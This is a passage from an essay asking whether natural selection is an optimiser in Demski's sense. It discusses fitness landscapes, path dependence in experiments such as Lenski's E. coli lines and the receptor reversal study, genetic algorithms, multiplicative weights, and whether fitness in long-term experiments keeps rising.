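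Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes by Adaptive Walks*, checked how general this is. When they put back the broken variants that Papkou and colleagues had left out, the number of peaks rose to 4,055, and 69.1 per cent of climbs ended in the top 14 per cent of peaks. They then analysed five other landscapes, including one for a yeast gene and one for the part of the coronavirus spike protein that attaches to human cells. Some of these are based on measurements of binding or brightness rather than fitness. Across all six landscapes, the share of climbs that ended in the top 14 per cent of peaks ranged from 32.4 to 96.9 per cent. On computer-generated landscapes with completely random fitness values, the share was about 25 per cent.

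Li and Zhang are right that the DHFR result isn't a general law. Their lowest figure is not much better than the result for random landscapes, but every landscape they tested exceeded the 14 per cent expected if all peaks were equally easy to reach. Wright's worry looks exaggerated for these small regions, but nobody can measure a whole protein in this way, let alone an organism. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the number of peaks is generally a poor guide to how easily populations reach the high ones, and propose measuring where populations end up instead.

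### Is there enough time?

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, replied to people who claim that evolution would need an impossible number of mutations. For a sequence of L positions, each with K possible letters, blind guessing takes about K to the power L attempts. With selection, they calculate, about

K log L

is enough. Their model works like Arthur's combination lock. After t rounds, the number of wrong letters has fallen to about Le^(−t/K), which drops below one when t is about K log L, using the natural logarithm. A protein with 100 positions and 20 amino acids would therefore take about 92 rounds instead of 10¹³⁰.

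The search needs far fewer attempts because each letter is scored independently of the others. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, a paper on another of Dawkins's computer models, notes that the weasel program assumes this independence. In proteins, the value of one amino acid often depends on the others, just as changing the second letter from O to E turns GONE into GENE but turns WORD into the meaningless WERD.

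The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev showed how much these interactions can slow a population down. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) separates easy landscapes, on which populations reach a local peak in a moderate number of steps, from hard ones, on which better neighbours are always available but populations can't reach even a local peak in any feasible time. A University of Oxford summary, *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, compares the result to a mountain turned into a maze.

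An example with three genes, each with versions 0 and 1, shows how a climb can become so long. Suppose that fitness increases in this order:

000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100.

Each step changes one gene and improves fitness, so a population can climb through all eight genotypes, although the peak at 100 is only one mutation away from the start. With 50 genes arranged in the same way, the climb can take 2⁵⁰ − 1 steps, or about 10¹⁵. This landscape has shortcuts, so a population that acquired the right mutation first by chance would reach the peak in one step.

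Kaznatcheev's earlier paper, *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), uses a standard model in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on a fixed number of other genes. When that number is two or more, some landscapes have starting points from which *every* uphill path to a local peak is exponentially long, meaning that its length multiplies as genes are added. Finding a local peak in this model is as hard as any problem in PLS, a class of problems where the task is to find a solution that no small change can improve.

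Computer scientists generally believe that some problems in PLS have no fast solution. If they are right, no evolutionary process can quickly reach a local peak on every landscape of this kind, even if it sometimes goes downhill. A single peak doesn't guarantee a quick climb either. The 2013 paper describes single-peaked landscapes without reciprocal sign epistasis on which a population takes an enormous number of steps on average, although a path with fewer steps than there are genes is always available. Selection favours any improvement that turns up, whether or not it lies on the short path.

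These results don't conflict with Wilf and Ewens's calculation, because the two concern different landscapes. Wilf and Ewens assume that letters contribute independently, that there is one fixed target and that selection never loses a correct letter. Kaznatcheev also keeps the landscape fixed but lets genes interact. He proves that hard landscapes exist, but calls their frequency in nature an open empirical question. The DHFR study can't settle this question, because nine positions are too few to show how the length of a climb grows with the number of positions.

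In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) calculated how long a population takes to find sequences with a new function. On many landscapes, the time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even when selection favours movement towards the target over a broad area. This makes it harder to dismiss slow landscapes as mathematical curiosities. Wilf and Ewens answer the claim that evolution must take as long as blind guessing, but they don't show that it is always fast.

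Natural selection can also be a powerful optimiser without reaching a fitness peak. A population that is still climbing after a billion generations may already be far fitter than nearly all possible genotypes, so it can score many bits on Yudkowsky's measure. The result matters more to biologists who assume that a trait has already reached its local optimum.

### Is every option still available?

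Demski defends local search by arguing that every option remains available even though the program considers only a few at a time. This is true in a strong sense for simulated annealing, because a terrible setting of the weights gets a low score, but the program can still hold it and move from it to something better. The programmer can also stop the run and restart it from any setting.

A population can produce a lethal genotype but can't evolve further from it. In the DHFR experiment, for example, bacteria without a working DHFR enzyme wouldn't normally have grown, so Papkou and colleagues gave them a different enzyme that does the same job, and switched it off before the fitness test. This let the researchers make practically all 262,144 variants. About half lie outside the connected piece, and nearly all of these are broken and have no working neighbour, so ordinary *E. coli* couldn't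 produce them by a single mutation from a working gene.

The chance of ten particular changes occurring together in one division of *E. coli* is about one in 10¹⁰¹. Since any number of mutations can occur in one division, one could still argue that no genotype is strictly impossible. If such unlikely genotypes count as available, natural selection meets Demski's requirement, but so would a process that generated DNA at random. Genotypes that natural selection has no route to would also count as merely taking a very long time to reach, which Demski's allowance for limited time would excuse.

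A more informative question is which genotypes a population could reach through survivable steps. Here A is right that natural selection is more restricted than simulated annealing, and Demski's defence of local search doesn't fully cover this restriction. How much of the space the restriction rules out depends on how many islands like ALSO and ALTO there are, which is unknown.

This restriction doesn't make natural selection a controller, because a population still compares a great many genotypes, including broken ones. A computer program that accepted only improvements and never restarted would get stuck at the same kinds of barrier, but it would still be searching. *Selection vs Control*, however, compares local search to a controller working inside a search, because the program has to choose where to look next and each trial uses resources. By that description, A has identified a control-like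 part of natural selection, which determines the genotypes a population can try next.

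## Do earlier steps decide which later steps are open?

In fish, a branch of the vagus nerve runs from the brain to the gills and passes behind one of the gill arteries. Mammals inherited this arrangement, but their nerve serves the voice box and their artery lies in the chest near the heart. The nerve on the left side therefore runs down the neck, loops under the aorta and returns to the throat. In a giraffe, this recurrent laryngeal nerve is more than four metres long, although the voice box is close to the head.

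As necks grew longer, a slightly longer nerve kept the voice box working. A direct nerve would have to grow on the other side of the artery it loops under in the embryo, and moving the nerve slightly in that direction has no benefit. In fewer than one person in a hundred, the right-hand nerve does take the direct route, because the artery it normally loops under has formed in a different place. So a mammal can have a direct nerve, but only if major blood vessels change first.

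The nerve is an example of path dependence, in which earlier steps affect which later steps are available or likely. Commenter A claimed that previous outputs heavily constrain each step of evolution, and that there is "no going back". These claims need different evidence, because a lineage could be constrained by its past and still be able to reverse earlier changes.

### Eighteen orders out of 120

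At the level of genes, path dependence usually comes from epistasis, meaning that a mutation's effect depends on the mutations already present. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that when a mutation helps only organisms that already carry certain others, selection can't favour it until those others are present. If every mutation had the same effect on fitness in every genome, later mutations wouldn't depend on earlier ones.

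*Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues, 2006) measured how many orders of mutation selection could follow in one bacterial gene. The gene codes for an enzyme that breaks down penicillin and related antibiotics. With five mutations in this gene, the concentration of the antibiotic cefotaxime needed to stop *E. coli* growing rises from 0.088 to 4,100 micrograms per millilitre. The five mutations can occur in 120 different orders. The researchers built all 32 combinations of the mutations, tested each one against the drug, and counted an order as open to selection only if resistance rose at every step. Only 18 of the 120 orders were open.

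The mutations G238S and M182T show why. G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down the drug but also less stable and more likely to clump. M182T makes the enzyme more stable but slightly less active. On its own, G238S raises the concentration needed from 0.088 to 1.4, while M182T has no detectable benefit. Once G238S is present, however, adding M182T raises the concentration 23-fold, from 1.4 to 32. Selection would therefore not favour M182T first, but would favour it after G238S.

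Some of the open orders are much more likely than others. Weinreich and colleagues calculated that half of all populations would follow one of only four orders if every helpful mutation had the same chance of spreading, and one of two if larger improvements were more likely to spread.

All 18 orders end at the same enzyme, so this is weaker support for A than it first appears. Each of the other 31 combinations has at least one further mutation that improves it, so a population can't get stuck before reaching that enzyme. Here, earlier steps affect the order of later mutations but not the final result. Weinreich and colleagues concluded that a rerun of protein evolution might be "surprisingly repetitive". Their design somewhat favours that conclusion, because they considered only five mutations already known to work well together. Other mutations might have led some populations to a different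 enzyme.

The 102 closed orders are also closed only under certain assumptions. As Wu et al. point out, studies like this one usually consider only direct paths, although a population can also lose a mutation and regain it later. In *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, Roy (2009) puts the number of possible routes, including such detours, at 18 billion. Only 27 of these raise resistance at every step, nine more than without detours. But Roy found that many more routes open up if some steps may leave resistance unchanged. A change of environment can also open steps. In *Environmental Dependence of Genetic Constraint*, de Vos, Poelwijk and colleagues (2013) studied a bacterial protein that switches genes on and off, and found that some steps closed to selection in one environment were open in another.

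### Twelve flasks and a freezer

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked in 1989 what would happen if we could rewind the "tape of life" and play it again. He thought that chance events would give a different result each time. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* contrasts his view with that of fellow palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who argued that evolution repeats itself because the problems organisms face have a limited number of workable solutions.

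Richard Lenski began an experiment in 1988 that allows biologists to rerun a short stretch of evolution. Blount (2011) describes the design in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*. Lenski founded twelve practically identical populations of *E. coli* from one clone. The bacteria reproduce asexually, and nothing passes between the flasks. Every day, someone transfers 1 per cent of each population to fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes a sample, which it can revive years later.

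The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. The liquid also contains about twelve times as much citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't take it up when oxygen is present. By about generation 31,500, one population had evolved this ability. Soon after generation 33,000, its citrate users had become the majority and the population had grown several times larger. According to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability after 70,000 generations.

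The ability to use citrate might have needed only a single extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any of the twelve populations at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that only this population had acquired. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by reviving cells from different points in the population's past and letting them evolve again. If a single rare mutation was enough, early cells should have produced citrate users as often as late ones.

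The replays began from 270 clones and produced 17 new citrate-using mutants, all descended from clones frozen at generation 20,000 or later. Blount also reports finding none among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor or another 9 trillion from clones of the first 15,000 generations.

Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, then identified the mutation that first allowed cells to grow on citrate in oxygen. It duplicated a stretch of DNA, placing a citrate-uptake gene that is normally silent in oxygen under the control of a switch that is active in oxygen. The first version gave only about a 1 per cent advantage. To test for epistasis with earlier mutations, the researchers put many copies of the new arrangement into the ancestor and into cells from three lineages that had coexisted in the flask.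 All of them could then grow on citrate, but the ancestor and two of the lineages grew poorly. Cells from the third lineage, in which the ability had originally evolved, grew better, so earlier mutations had made the final step more beneficial.

Not everyone accepts that this explains the long delay. The Scientist's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* reported on a rival study in which direct selection produced citrate users within about a hundred generations. This is good evidence that *E. coli* doesn't need 30,000 generations of preparation in every setting, but it doesn't explain why late cells did better than early ones in the replays, where both faced the same conditions. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, attribute the outcome partly to competition, because a lineage had to keep its potential to use citrate until competition subsided.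 History can therefore affect both what a mutation does and which rivals its carriers compete with.

### The receptor that couldn't go back

Earlier steps made a later one possible in the citrate experiment, but they can also block one. *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution* (Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton, 2009) reports such a case. The glucocorticoid receptor is a protein that responds to the stress hormone cortisol. Its ancestor, more than 400 million years ago, responded to several hormones, including aldosterone. The researchers inferred the sequences of two ancient receptors from those of living animals and made the proteins. They put each one into cells that produced light when the receptor was active, and tested which hormones switched it on.

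The older receptor had the broad response, while the younger one, from about 40 million years later, responded only to cortisol. They differ by 37 amino acids, and earlier work had traced the new preference to seven of them. Bridgham and colleagues changed these seven back in the younger receptor, expecting the old function to return, but the receptor stopped working.

Five of the other 30 changes were responsible. They replaced amino acids that had supported helix 7, a part of the old protein that the main mutations moved. Once the helix had moved, these supports could change without harm, and some of the changes probably improved the response to cortisol. But if the helix moves back without its old supports, nothing holds it in place. When the researchers restored all five supports as well as the seven original amino acids, the old function returned almost completely.

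A population under selection for the old function could not reach this combination through steps that each improve that function. Restoring the supports first doesn't improve the old function and usually makes the receptor worse, while restoring the helix first destroys the receptor. Yet the old receptor is fairly close in sequence to the new one, and animals once had it.

This is the best evidence for A's "no going back", but it has limits. Bridgham and colleagues tested only the direct route, and other mutations might compensate for the lost supports. They also define reversal strictly. If the receptor regained its response to aldosterone through a different structure, they would call that a new invention, but it would score just as well under an optimiser that scores only function. They expect changes that depend on a single mutation, or on several that act independently, to reverse easily.

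Two later studies of hormone receptors suggest different answers. In *Historical contingency and its biophysical basis in glucocorticoid receptor evolution*, Harms and Thornton (2014) studied the original forward change, which had required some preparatory mutations. They searched thousands of variants of the ancestral receptor for other mutations that could have made the change possible, and found only the historical ones. In *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, Metzger, Park and colleagues (2024) found that epistasis can also create opportunities. In their receptor, interactions between pairs of amino acids put proteins with different functions close together in sequence, so a single mutation could often switch one function to another. Epistasis makes a mutation's effect depend on earlier mutations, but whether this closes more routes than it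 opens varies from case to case.

### Arriving at the same place

Similar populations often adapt in similar ways, which is evidence against history being decisive. In 2012, Olivier Tenaillon and colleagues described 115 populations of *E. coli* that had evolved for 2,000 generations at 42.2 degrees Celsius, a stressful temperature for their ancestor. They sequenced one genome from each population and found 1,331 mutations. Two populations seldom shared exactly the same mutation, but the mutations repeatedly occurred in the same genes and groups of genes that work together.

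Lenski's twelve populations also changed in parallel. According to Blount, all twelve became fitter than the ancestor, grew larger cells and lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose, and at least three genes acquired mutations in every population. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, a recent comparison of two yeasts over 10,000 generations, describes a similar pattern in experiments of this kind, in which the rise in fitness and the genes involved are often repeatable but the exact mutations and their order usually aren't.

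Outside the laboratory, *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico have independently evolved similar sets of body types suited to similar places in the vegetation. In bryozoans, which are small colonial aquatic animals, a protective shield evolved from spines. The shield did not appear until about 22 million years after the spines, but it then evolved several times. An adaptation can therefore depend completely on an earlier step and still be very likely in the long run.

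Both patterns can also appear in a single *E. coli* experiment. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports frequent historical contingency as well as the parallelism in its title. It notes that biologists use "contingency" both for an unlikely event and for an event that depends on another one. Repetition is evidence that an event was not unlikely, but only weak evidence that it did not depend on another, because populations that share a starting point also share the history that made some steps easier than others. Blount makes a similar argument about repeated evolution in general. If a lineage's past has left it only a few options, we should expect its descendants to keep evolving in the same few ways.

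A better test starts with populations that have different histories. The populations at 42.2 degrees had tended to adapt through mutations in one of two genes, *rpoB* or *rho*. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* describes moving bacteria with these different histories to 19 degrees. Bacteria with different histories adapted through different sets of genes, and how much fitter they became also depended on their history. In viruses, history can affect the genotype without affecting the phenotype, as *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports. Day geckos in the Indian Ocean, like *Anolis*, have spread repeatedly through similar islands, but they evolved a different range of body types and divided up their surroundings differently. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the islands may differ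 in subtle ways.

### Flies that went back

Henrique Teotónio and Michael Rose tested reversal directly in fruit flies. Their laboratory had spent many generations selecting different populations for traits such as late reproduction or resistance to starvation. In a study published in 2000, they returned 25 of these populations to the ancestral conditions for 50 generations. Some traits returned fully to their ancestral values and others didn't, depending on the trait and the population's history. In a 2009 genetic study of such populations, fitness in the old environment had recovered completely, but the frequencies of gene variants had gone only part of the way back.

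The flies did this so quickly because they didn't have to wait for new mutations. Selection had made some old variants rare without eliminating them. Suppose an old variant survives in 1 per cent of a population, and its ratio to the newer variant grows by 5 per cent per generation once conditions change back. It will make up half the population after about 94 generations. A variant that has disappeared would have to arise again and then survive while it is still rare and easily lost.

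*Beyond fixation*, a recent replay study, moved populations that had long lived under one of two selection regimes to the other. In both directions, the moved populations came to resemble those that had lived under the new regime all along, with few remaining genetic differences. Replicate populations also followed very similar genetic paths. The study concludes that these results are strong evidence against a dominant role for history, and attributes them to variants that selection had never removed.

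That conclusion is reasonable for populations with many old variants, but it doesn't extend to Lenski's bacteria, which started as a single clone, or to a receptor whose old form disappeared hundreds of millions of years ago. *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (Patton, Meraz and colleagues, 2025) found that history did restrict how *E. coli* diversified.

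Old gene variants can affect evolution in the wild for thousands of years. When marine sticklebacks colonised lakes left by melting glaciers within the last 12,000 years, populations in many lakes lost most of their bony armour as the same old version of a gene called *eda* spread through them. That version survives at low frequency in the sea. Evolutionary changes can therefore sometimes be reversed, but they become nearly irreversible when the old variants are gone and later mutations have come to depend on the change.

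### Can evolution start again?

A search program that accepts only improvements also depends on its starting point, but its programmer can run it again from new random points and keep the best result. If one run in ten reaches the highest peak, 20 independent runs have an 88 per cent chance of reaching it at least once.

Whether epistasis violates Demski's requirement that an option's quality be independent of earlier choices depends on what counts as an option. If the options are single mutations, M182T violates the requirement, because its value depends on whether G238S came first. If they are whole genotypes, the requirement holds, because the enzyme with all five mutations is equally resistant whichever order they arrived in. In that case, history changes which genotypes a population can try next. *Selection vs Control* gives game playing as an example of choices that change which options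 are available. A chess player who has lost a queen, for instance, can't make any more queen moves unless a pawn reaches the far side of the board.

Lenski's laboratory can restart a population from a frozen sample. In January 2003, a researcher noticed that one flask had turned unusually cloudy. Suspecting contamination, the laboratory threw the population away and restarted it in March from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks, it was cloudy again. Bacteria that could use citrate had caused the cloudiness both times.

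Nature has no such freezer, but its many populations can partly substitute for restarts. Lenski's twelve flasks work much like twelve runs of a program from one starting point. A biologist with only one flask would probably have concluded that *E. coli* never evolves citrate use in these conditions. Most new populations in the wild are poorer substitutes, because their founders bring their evolved genomes with them. These populations can diverge from one another, but none of them returns to the beginning. Every giraffe population, for example, inherits the looping nerve.

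The surroundings may also have changed. *Presence of a biofilm beneficiary alters the evolutionary trajectory*, another recent study, replayed a soil bacterium's evolution from its ancestor, both alone and with different versions of a partner species, and found that the partner's presence altered how the bacterium evolved. Even if a lineage returned to its old genotype, it would live among neighbours that had continued to evolve.

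A programmer who restarts a search compares the results and keeps the best one. The bacteria that evolved to use citrate couldn't leave their flask, so the other eleven populations gained nothing from the change. In the wild, migrants can carry a successful variant to another population, bacteria can pass genes to other species, and one species can displace another. Separate lineages therefore make up for path dependence only to the extent that they exchange genes or compete. Twelve populations evolving in parallel are still twelve separate controllers unless something compares their results and uses the comparison to decide what to try next.

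## Does natural selection have a final output?

Commenter A said that evolution has no final output distinct from the process itself. Simulated annealing does have one, because it tries thousands of candidates but only the one it returns goes into use. A programmer can compare twelve runs because each has ended and returned an answer. In natural selection, the wolves that show whether longer legs are an advantage are also the wolves that hunt, breed and make up the species. No generation exists just to test traits for a later one.

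Evolution doesn't stop on its own. ASU News' *Cyber-evolution* (2021) describes this open-endedness, the lack of any established final state, as one of evolution's startling features. It adds that some artificial life programs have achieved open-endedness to some degree, so the lack of an end point doesn't by itself distinguish nature from computing.

### Practice runs and real bets

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski uses neural network training to explain offline optimisation. It doesn't matter if the network performs badly for millions of rounds, as long as it eventually works well. A company wouldn't train the same network on a live website, though, because every bad answer would reach a customer. That would be an online problem, in which each outcome counts.

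Demski's main example of an online problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. The rates never change, so her earlier choices don't affect how good the later ones are. Demski still considers this a control problem, because each pull gives the gambler a real win or loss as well as information.

Suppose one machine pays a coin on 60 per cent of pulls and another on 50 per cent, and the gambler has 1,000 pulls. If she only wanted to know which machine was better, she could pull each 500 times and would almost certainly get the right answer. But she would expect to win 550 coins, 50 fewer than if she had used the better machine throughout. To win more, she has to start favouring the machine that looks better before she is sure, and she may then favour the wrong one.

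By this test natural selection is online. If short-legged wolves raise fewer cubs, the missing cubs are a real loss to the next generation. While a better variant replaces an older one, carriers of the older variant die early or leave fewer offspring. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane added up these losses over the whole replacement in *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957).

The simplest case is a species with one copy of each gene, in which the older variant has a small disadvantage s. When the new variant has frequency p, selection removes a fraction s(1 − p) of the population in that generation. Over the whole replacement, the losses come to about

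ln(1/p₀)

times the size of the population, where p₀ is the new variant's starting frequency. If it starts at one in 10,000, the price is about 9.2 times the population. This is true whether s is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, because weaker selection removes fewer individuals per generation but takes proportionately longer. For species with two copies of each gene, Haldane took 30 times the population as a typical price. A species that could spare 10 per cent of its members in each generation would then complete one replacement about every 300 generations.

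These deaths would sometimes happen even without selection. If a territory can feed only two of every ten cubs, eight will die even if they are all identical, and selection affects only which eight. But a population loses members when selection removes bad candidates, whereas simulated annealing only uses computer time.

### The same dispute over genetic algorithms

Computer scientists argued about a similar question long before Demski's post. A genetic algorithm is a program that imitates natural selection. It begins with a population of random strings, scores each one, and makes more copies of those with higher scores. Mutation changes some of the symbols, and crossover combines parts of two strings. John Holland, who pioneered the method, analysed it in 1975 as a kind of bandit problem, in which the program must divide a limited number of trials among options of unknown value.

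Kenneth De Jong's doctoral thesis of the same year measured the performance of these programs in two ways. Online performance is the average score of all the strings tried so far. Offline performance is the average of the best scores found up to each trial. If four strings score 3, 7, 2 and 8, online performance is 5. The best scores so far are 3, 7, 7 and 8, so offline performance is 6.25. The third string's low score reduces online performance but not offline performance, which counts the earlier 7 again.

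De Jong later stated a stronger conclusion in the title of a workshop paper, *Genetic Algorithms are NOT Function Optimizers* (1992). One of his examples is a program that looks for the number between 0 and 4 with the largest square. It writes each number as a string of 14 zeros and ones, so the best string is all ones. That string appears once in the list De Jong prints for generation 200 but is missing from the list for generation 500, where the best string has only one zero and scores 0.05 per cent less.

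In a program like this, both good and bad strings soon disappear, because each generation replaces the one before. If the population is small, drift can also remove a symbol that the best string contains. Mutation could in theory restore it, but De Jong notes that the chance of producing the best string may fall below one in ten billion. Once most strings score between 99 and 100, the program barely favours a score of 100 over one of 99.988.

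People who want the best string therefore keep a separate record of the highest scorer so far, even if it has left the population. The basic algorithm runs without this record.

De Jong thought that Holland's account was the best available description of what the basic algorithm does. In that account, the program makes a series of decisions based on noisy scores, when the payoffs are unknown in advance and may be changing. It performs well if its *total* payoff is high. It would then be a mistake to give up many scores of 99 to look for the last hundredth of a point, or to search a poor region for a single hidden peak. De Jong left open whether real programs come close to the best possible total.

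The two aims can conflict. Keeping the best string in the population at all times can make a genetic algorithm better at finding the best one, as can exaggerating small differences in score. But De Jong says many such changes are known to reduce the total payoff. Even with improvements, genetic algorithms aren't always the best tool for finding a single answer. Juels and Wattenberg, in *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms*, found that simple hill climbing did as well as or better than genetic algorithms designed for two standard problems.

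De Jong believed the same was true of evolution, whose role he described as exploring and adapting to changing landscapes. This supports A's claim that evolution is online. But a genetic algorithm makes many strings, scores them and copies the better ones, which is how Demski describes selection. De Jong's argument is about what these programs are good for, so it is compatible with that description of how they work.

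### Genes and financial advisers

A mathematical argument also supports the online view. In *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014) found that the equations of natural selection match multiplicative weights, a standard method of online learning, when sex recombines genes and fitness differences are small.

Chastain (2017), in *The Multiplicative Weight Updates Method for Evolutionary Biology*, introduces the method with a story about financial advisers. Every day an investor hears from n advisers and follows one of them. She then learns what each adviser's tip would have earned, a gain g between −1 and 1. She starts by giving every adviser the same probability and changes adviser i's probability each day to

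p′ᵢ = pᵢ(1 + εgᵢ)/Z,

where ε is a small positive number and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Computer scientists measure her success by her regret, the amount by which her total falls short of what the best single adviser would have earned her. The method guarantees low regret even if an enemy chooses the gains. By the bound that Chastain gives, with ten advisers, 10,000 days and a suitable ε, she can expect a regret of at most about 300, or 0.03 per day.

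This is an online problem in Demski's sense, since every day's gain counts. It is easier than the bandit problem because the investor sees how every tip turned out, whereas the gambler sees only the result from the machine she chose. A large population is more like the investor, because all its variants face the same winter.

In the genetic version, each gene replaces an investor and its alleles replace her advisers. An allele's frequency plays the part of the probability. If the fitness of each combination of alleles is 1 + εΔ, with Δ between −1 and 1, an allele's frequency x changes to

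x′ = x(1 + εd)/X,

where d is the average Δ of the individuals that carry the allele, and X makes the frequencies add up to one.

Suppose that ε is 0.01 and that allele A gives a fitness of 1.01 alongside B but 0.99 alongside b. Its rival a always gives 1.00. If 80 per cent of the population carries B, the average Δ for A is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. If A starts at 50 per cent, its new frequency is

0.5 × 1.006/(0.5 × 1.006 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5015.

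If only 20 per cent carried B, A would instead fall to about 49.85 per cent. Selection therefore favours alleles that do well in the combinations in which they usually occur. Chastain calls this "mixability".

The connection was already known for asexual populations. The paper *Making the most of potential* points out that the equation for asexual selection, p′ = pw/W, is a limiting case of the investor's rule. Sex makes the result less obvious because recombination keeps breaking up the combinations of alleles that determine fitness. The proof assumes an infinite population, random mating, no mutation, and fitness differences small enough that alleles of different genes keep combining almost at random.

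Chastain shows that the rule can also be read as optimisation. In each generation, a gene's allele frequencies are approximately those that would maximise

Σ xU − (1/ε) Σ x ln x,

where U is an allele's total payoff over all the generations so far. The second part is the entropy, which is higher when the alleles are more evenly mixed, divided by ε. Chastain suggests that this might help to explain how populations stay diverse, because the weaker the selection, the more the entropy counts. He concedes that in the model one allele of each gene eventually takes over, and that the population may end on a merely local peak. An earlier paper by the same group, *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), notes that in actual evolution "nothing ever stabilizes", because mutation keeps adding new alleles.

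### What the guarantee leaves out

*On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Meir and Parkes, 2015) identifies a technical gap in this argument. Even if alleles of different genes begin by combining at random, selection immediately makes some combinations more common than chance would predict. In an example with large fitness differences, one combination makes up 9.4 per cent of the population after one generation, compared with 8.8 per cent under random combination. The error is smaller when fitness differences are small, but it can build up until the population reaches a different end state from the one the simple rule predicts.

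They also showed that if the rule takes these correlations into account, it gives each gene's allele frequencies exactly, however strong selection is. It doesn't specify how the alleles of different genes combine.

Their other criticism, which matters more here, is that low regret doesn't ensure high fitness. In the earlier example with two peaks, a population that is entirely ab can't gain by changing either gene alone, so neither gene has any regret, although AB would be fitter. Meir and Parkes conclude that the population can end on the worst local peak and still satisfy the low-regret guarantee. In their simulations with random fitness values, most populations didn't reach the best combination.

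The 2025 paper *Game changing mutation* argues that Chastain and colleagues did not show that the process settles down or that fitness constantly rises. Meir and Parkes accept that the process settles down when selection is weak enough, but they credit the proof to earlier work in biology.

Chastain and colleagues asked what algorithm could have produced all of life in three and a half billion years. The evolutionary geneticist Nick Barton told Quanta Magazine, in *The Game Theory of Life* (2014), that he didn't think they had found it. Barton, Novak and Paixão accept the equivalence in their commentary, *Diverse forms of selection in evolution and computer science*. They say it depends on one's perspective whether the equivalence explains the success of natural selection or the success of the algorithms.

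The basic comparison still holds despite these criticisms. Under the model's assumptions, selection changes allele frequencies much as an online learner changes its bets. The comparison supports the claim that evolution is online, but it doesn't show that evolution is especially good at finding the fittest organism.

### A curve with no ceiling in sight

If a population in a constant environment reached a fitness peak and stayed there, we could call the genotype at that peak the final output of natural selection. Lenski's *E. coli* populations are a good test case because they have lived in the same conditions since 1988.

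Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*, followed the fitness of all twelve populations for 50,000 generations. They measured fitness by growing evolved bacteria together with the ancestor and dividing one growth rate by the other. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the two curves that the earlier study fitted to the results. One is a hyperbola,

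w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431),

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. It can never rise above 1.7007. The other is a power law,

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950,

which rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit.

Both curves fit well, with correlations of 0.969 and 0.981 according to Lenski's lecture slides, but they make different predictions. When the researchers fitted them to the first 20,000 generations only, the hyperbola underestimated later fitness, while the power law predicted it accurately. The 2015 study tested both against 10,000 further generations, using more than 1,100 competitions. It covered nine populations, because the standard test no longer worked for the other three. The average gains in fitness were as follows:

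| Generations | Hyperbola predicts | Power law predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The hyperbola's predictions were clearly too low. The power law did better, although over the full 20,000 generations the populations gained slightly more than it predicted. The gains didn't visibly slow from the first period to the second, but with nine populations and such small changes, a slowdown would be hard to detect.

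No experiment of this length can rule out a distant upper limit on fitness. Lenski and colleagues say only that adaptation can continue "indefinitely—or at least for a long time". In *An Analysis of Fitness in Long-Term Asexual Evolution Experiments*, Wiser (2015) concludes that after 50,000 generations the populations were still too far from any fitness peak for him to detect one. He found the same pattern in Avida, a computer system in which small programs copy themselves and evolve.

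The power law also predicts only modest gains. By its formula, the bacteria will be twice as fit as their ancestor after about 286,000 generations, which at 6.6 generations a day is nearly 120 years from the start, and three times as fit after some 20 million generations, or about 8,500 years.

A population in the wild is even less likely to finish adapting, because its environment changes all the time. The evolutionary biologist Louise Johnson made this point about the experiment in The Scientist's *Constant Evolution*.

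### Stopping the process and keeping the result

A process that never finishes can still be an optimiser. Many search programs let the user stop at any time and take whatever they have found, and they are useful as long as later answers tend to be better. In Lenski's populations, later generations likewise tend to be fitter. For the 2015 study, his laboratory took a clone from one population at generation 40,000 and used it as the standard competitor in the fitness tests. That clone was an output in the ordinary sense, and removing it did not affect how the population evolved, since the laboratory discards 99 per cent of each population every day.

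But stopping later doesn't always give a better result. In the example of cooperators and defectors, mean fitness falls for as long as the process runs. A population may also have lost the best genotype it ever contained, as De Jong's vanishing string shows, so anyone who wants that genotype has to save it while it is still present.

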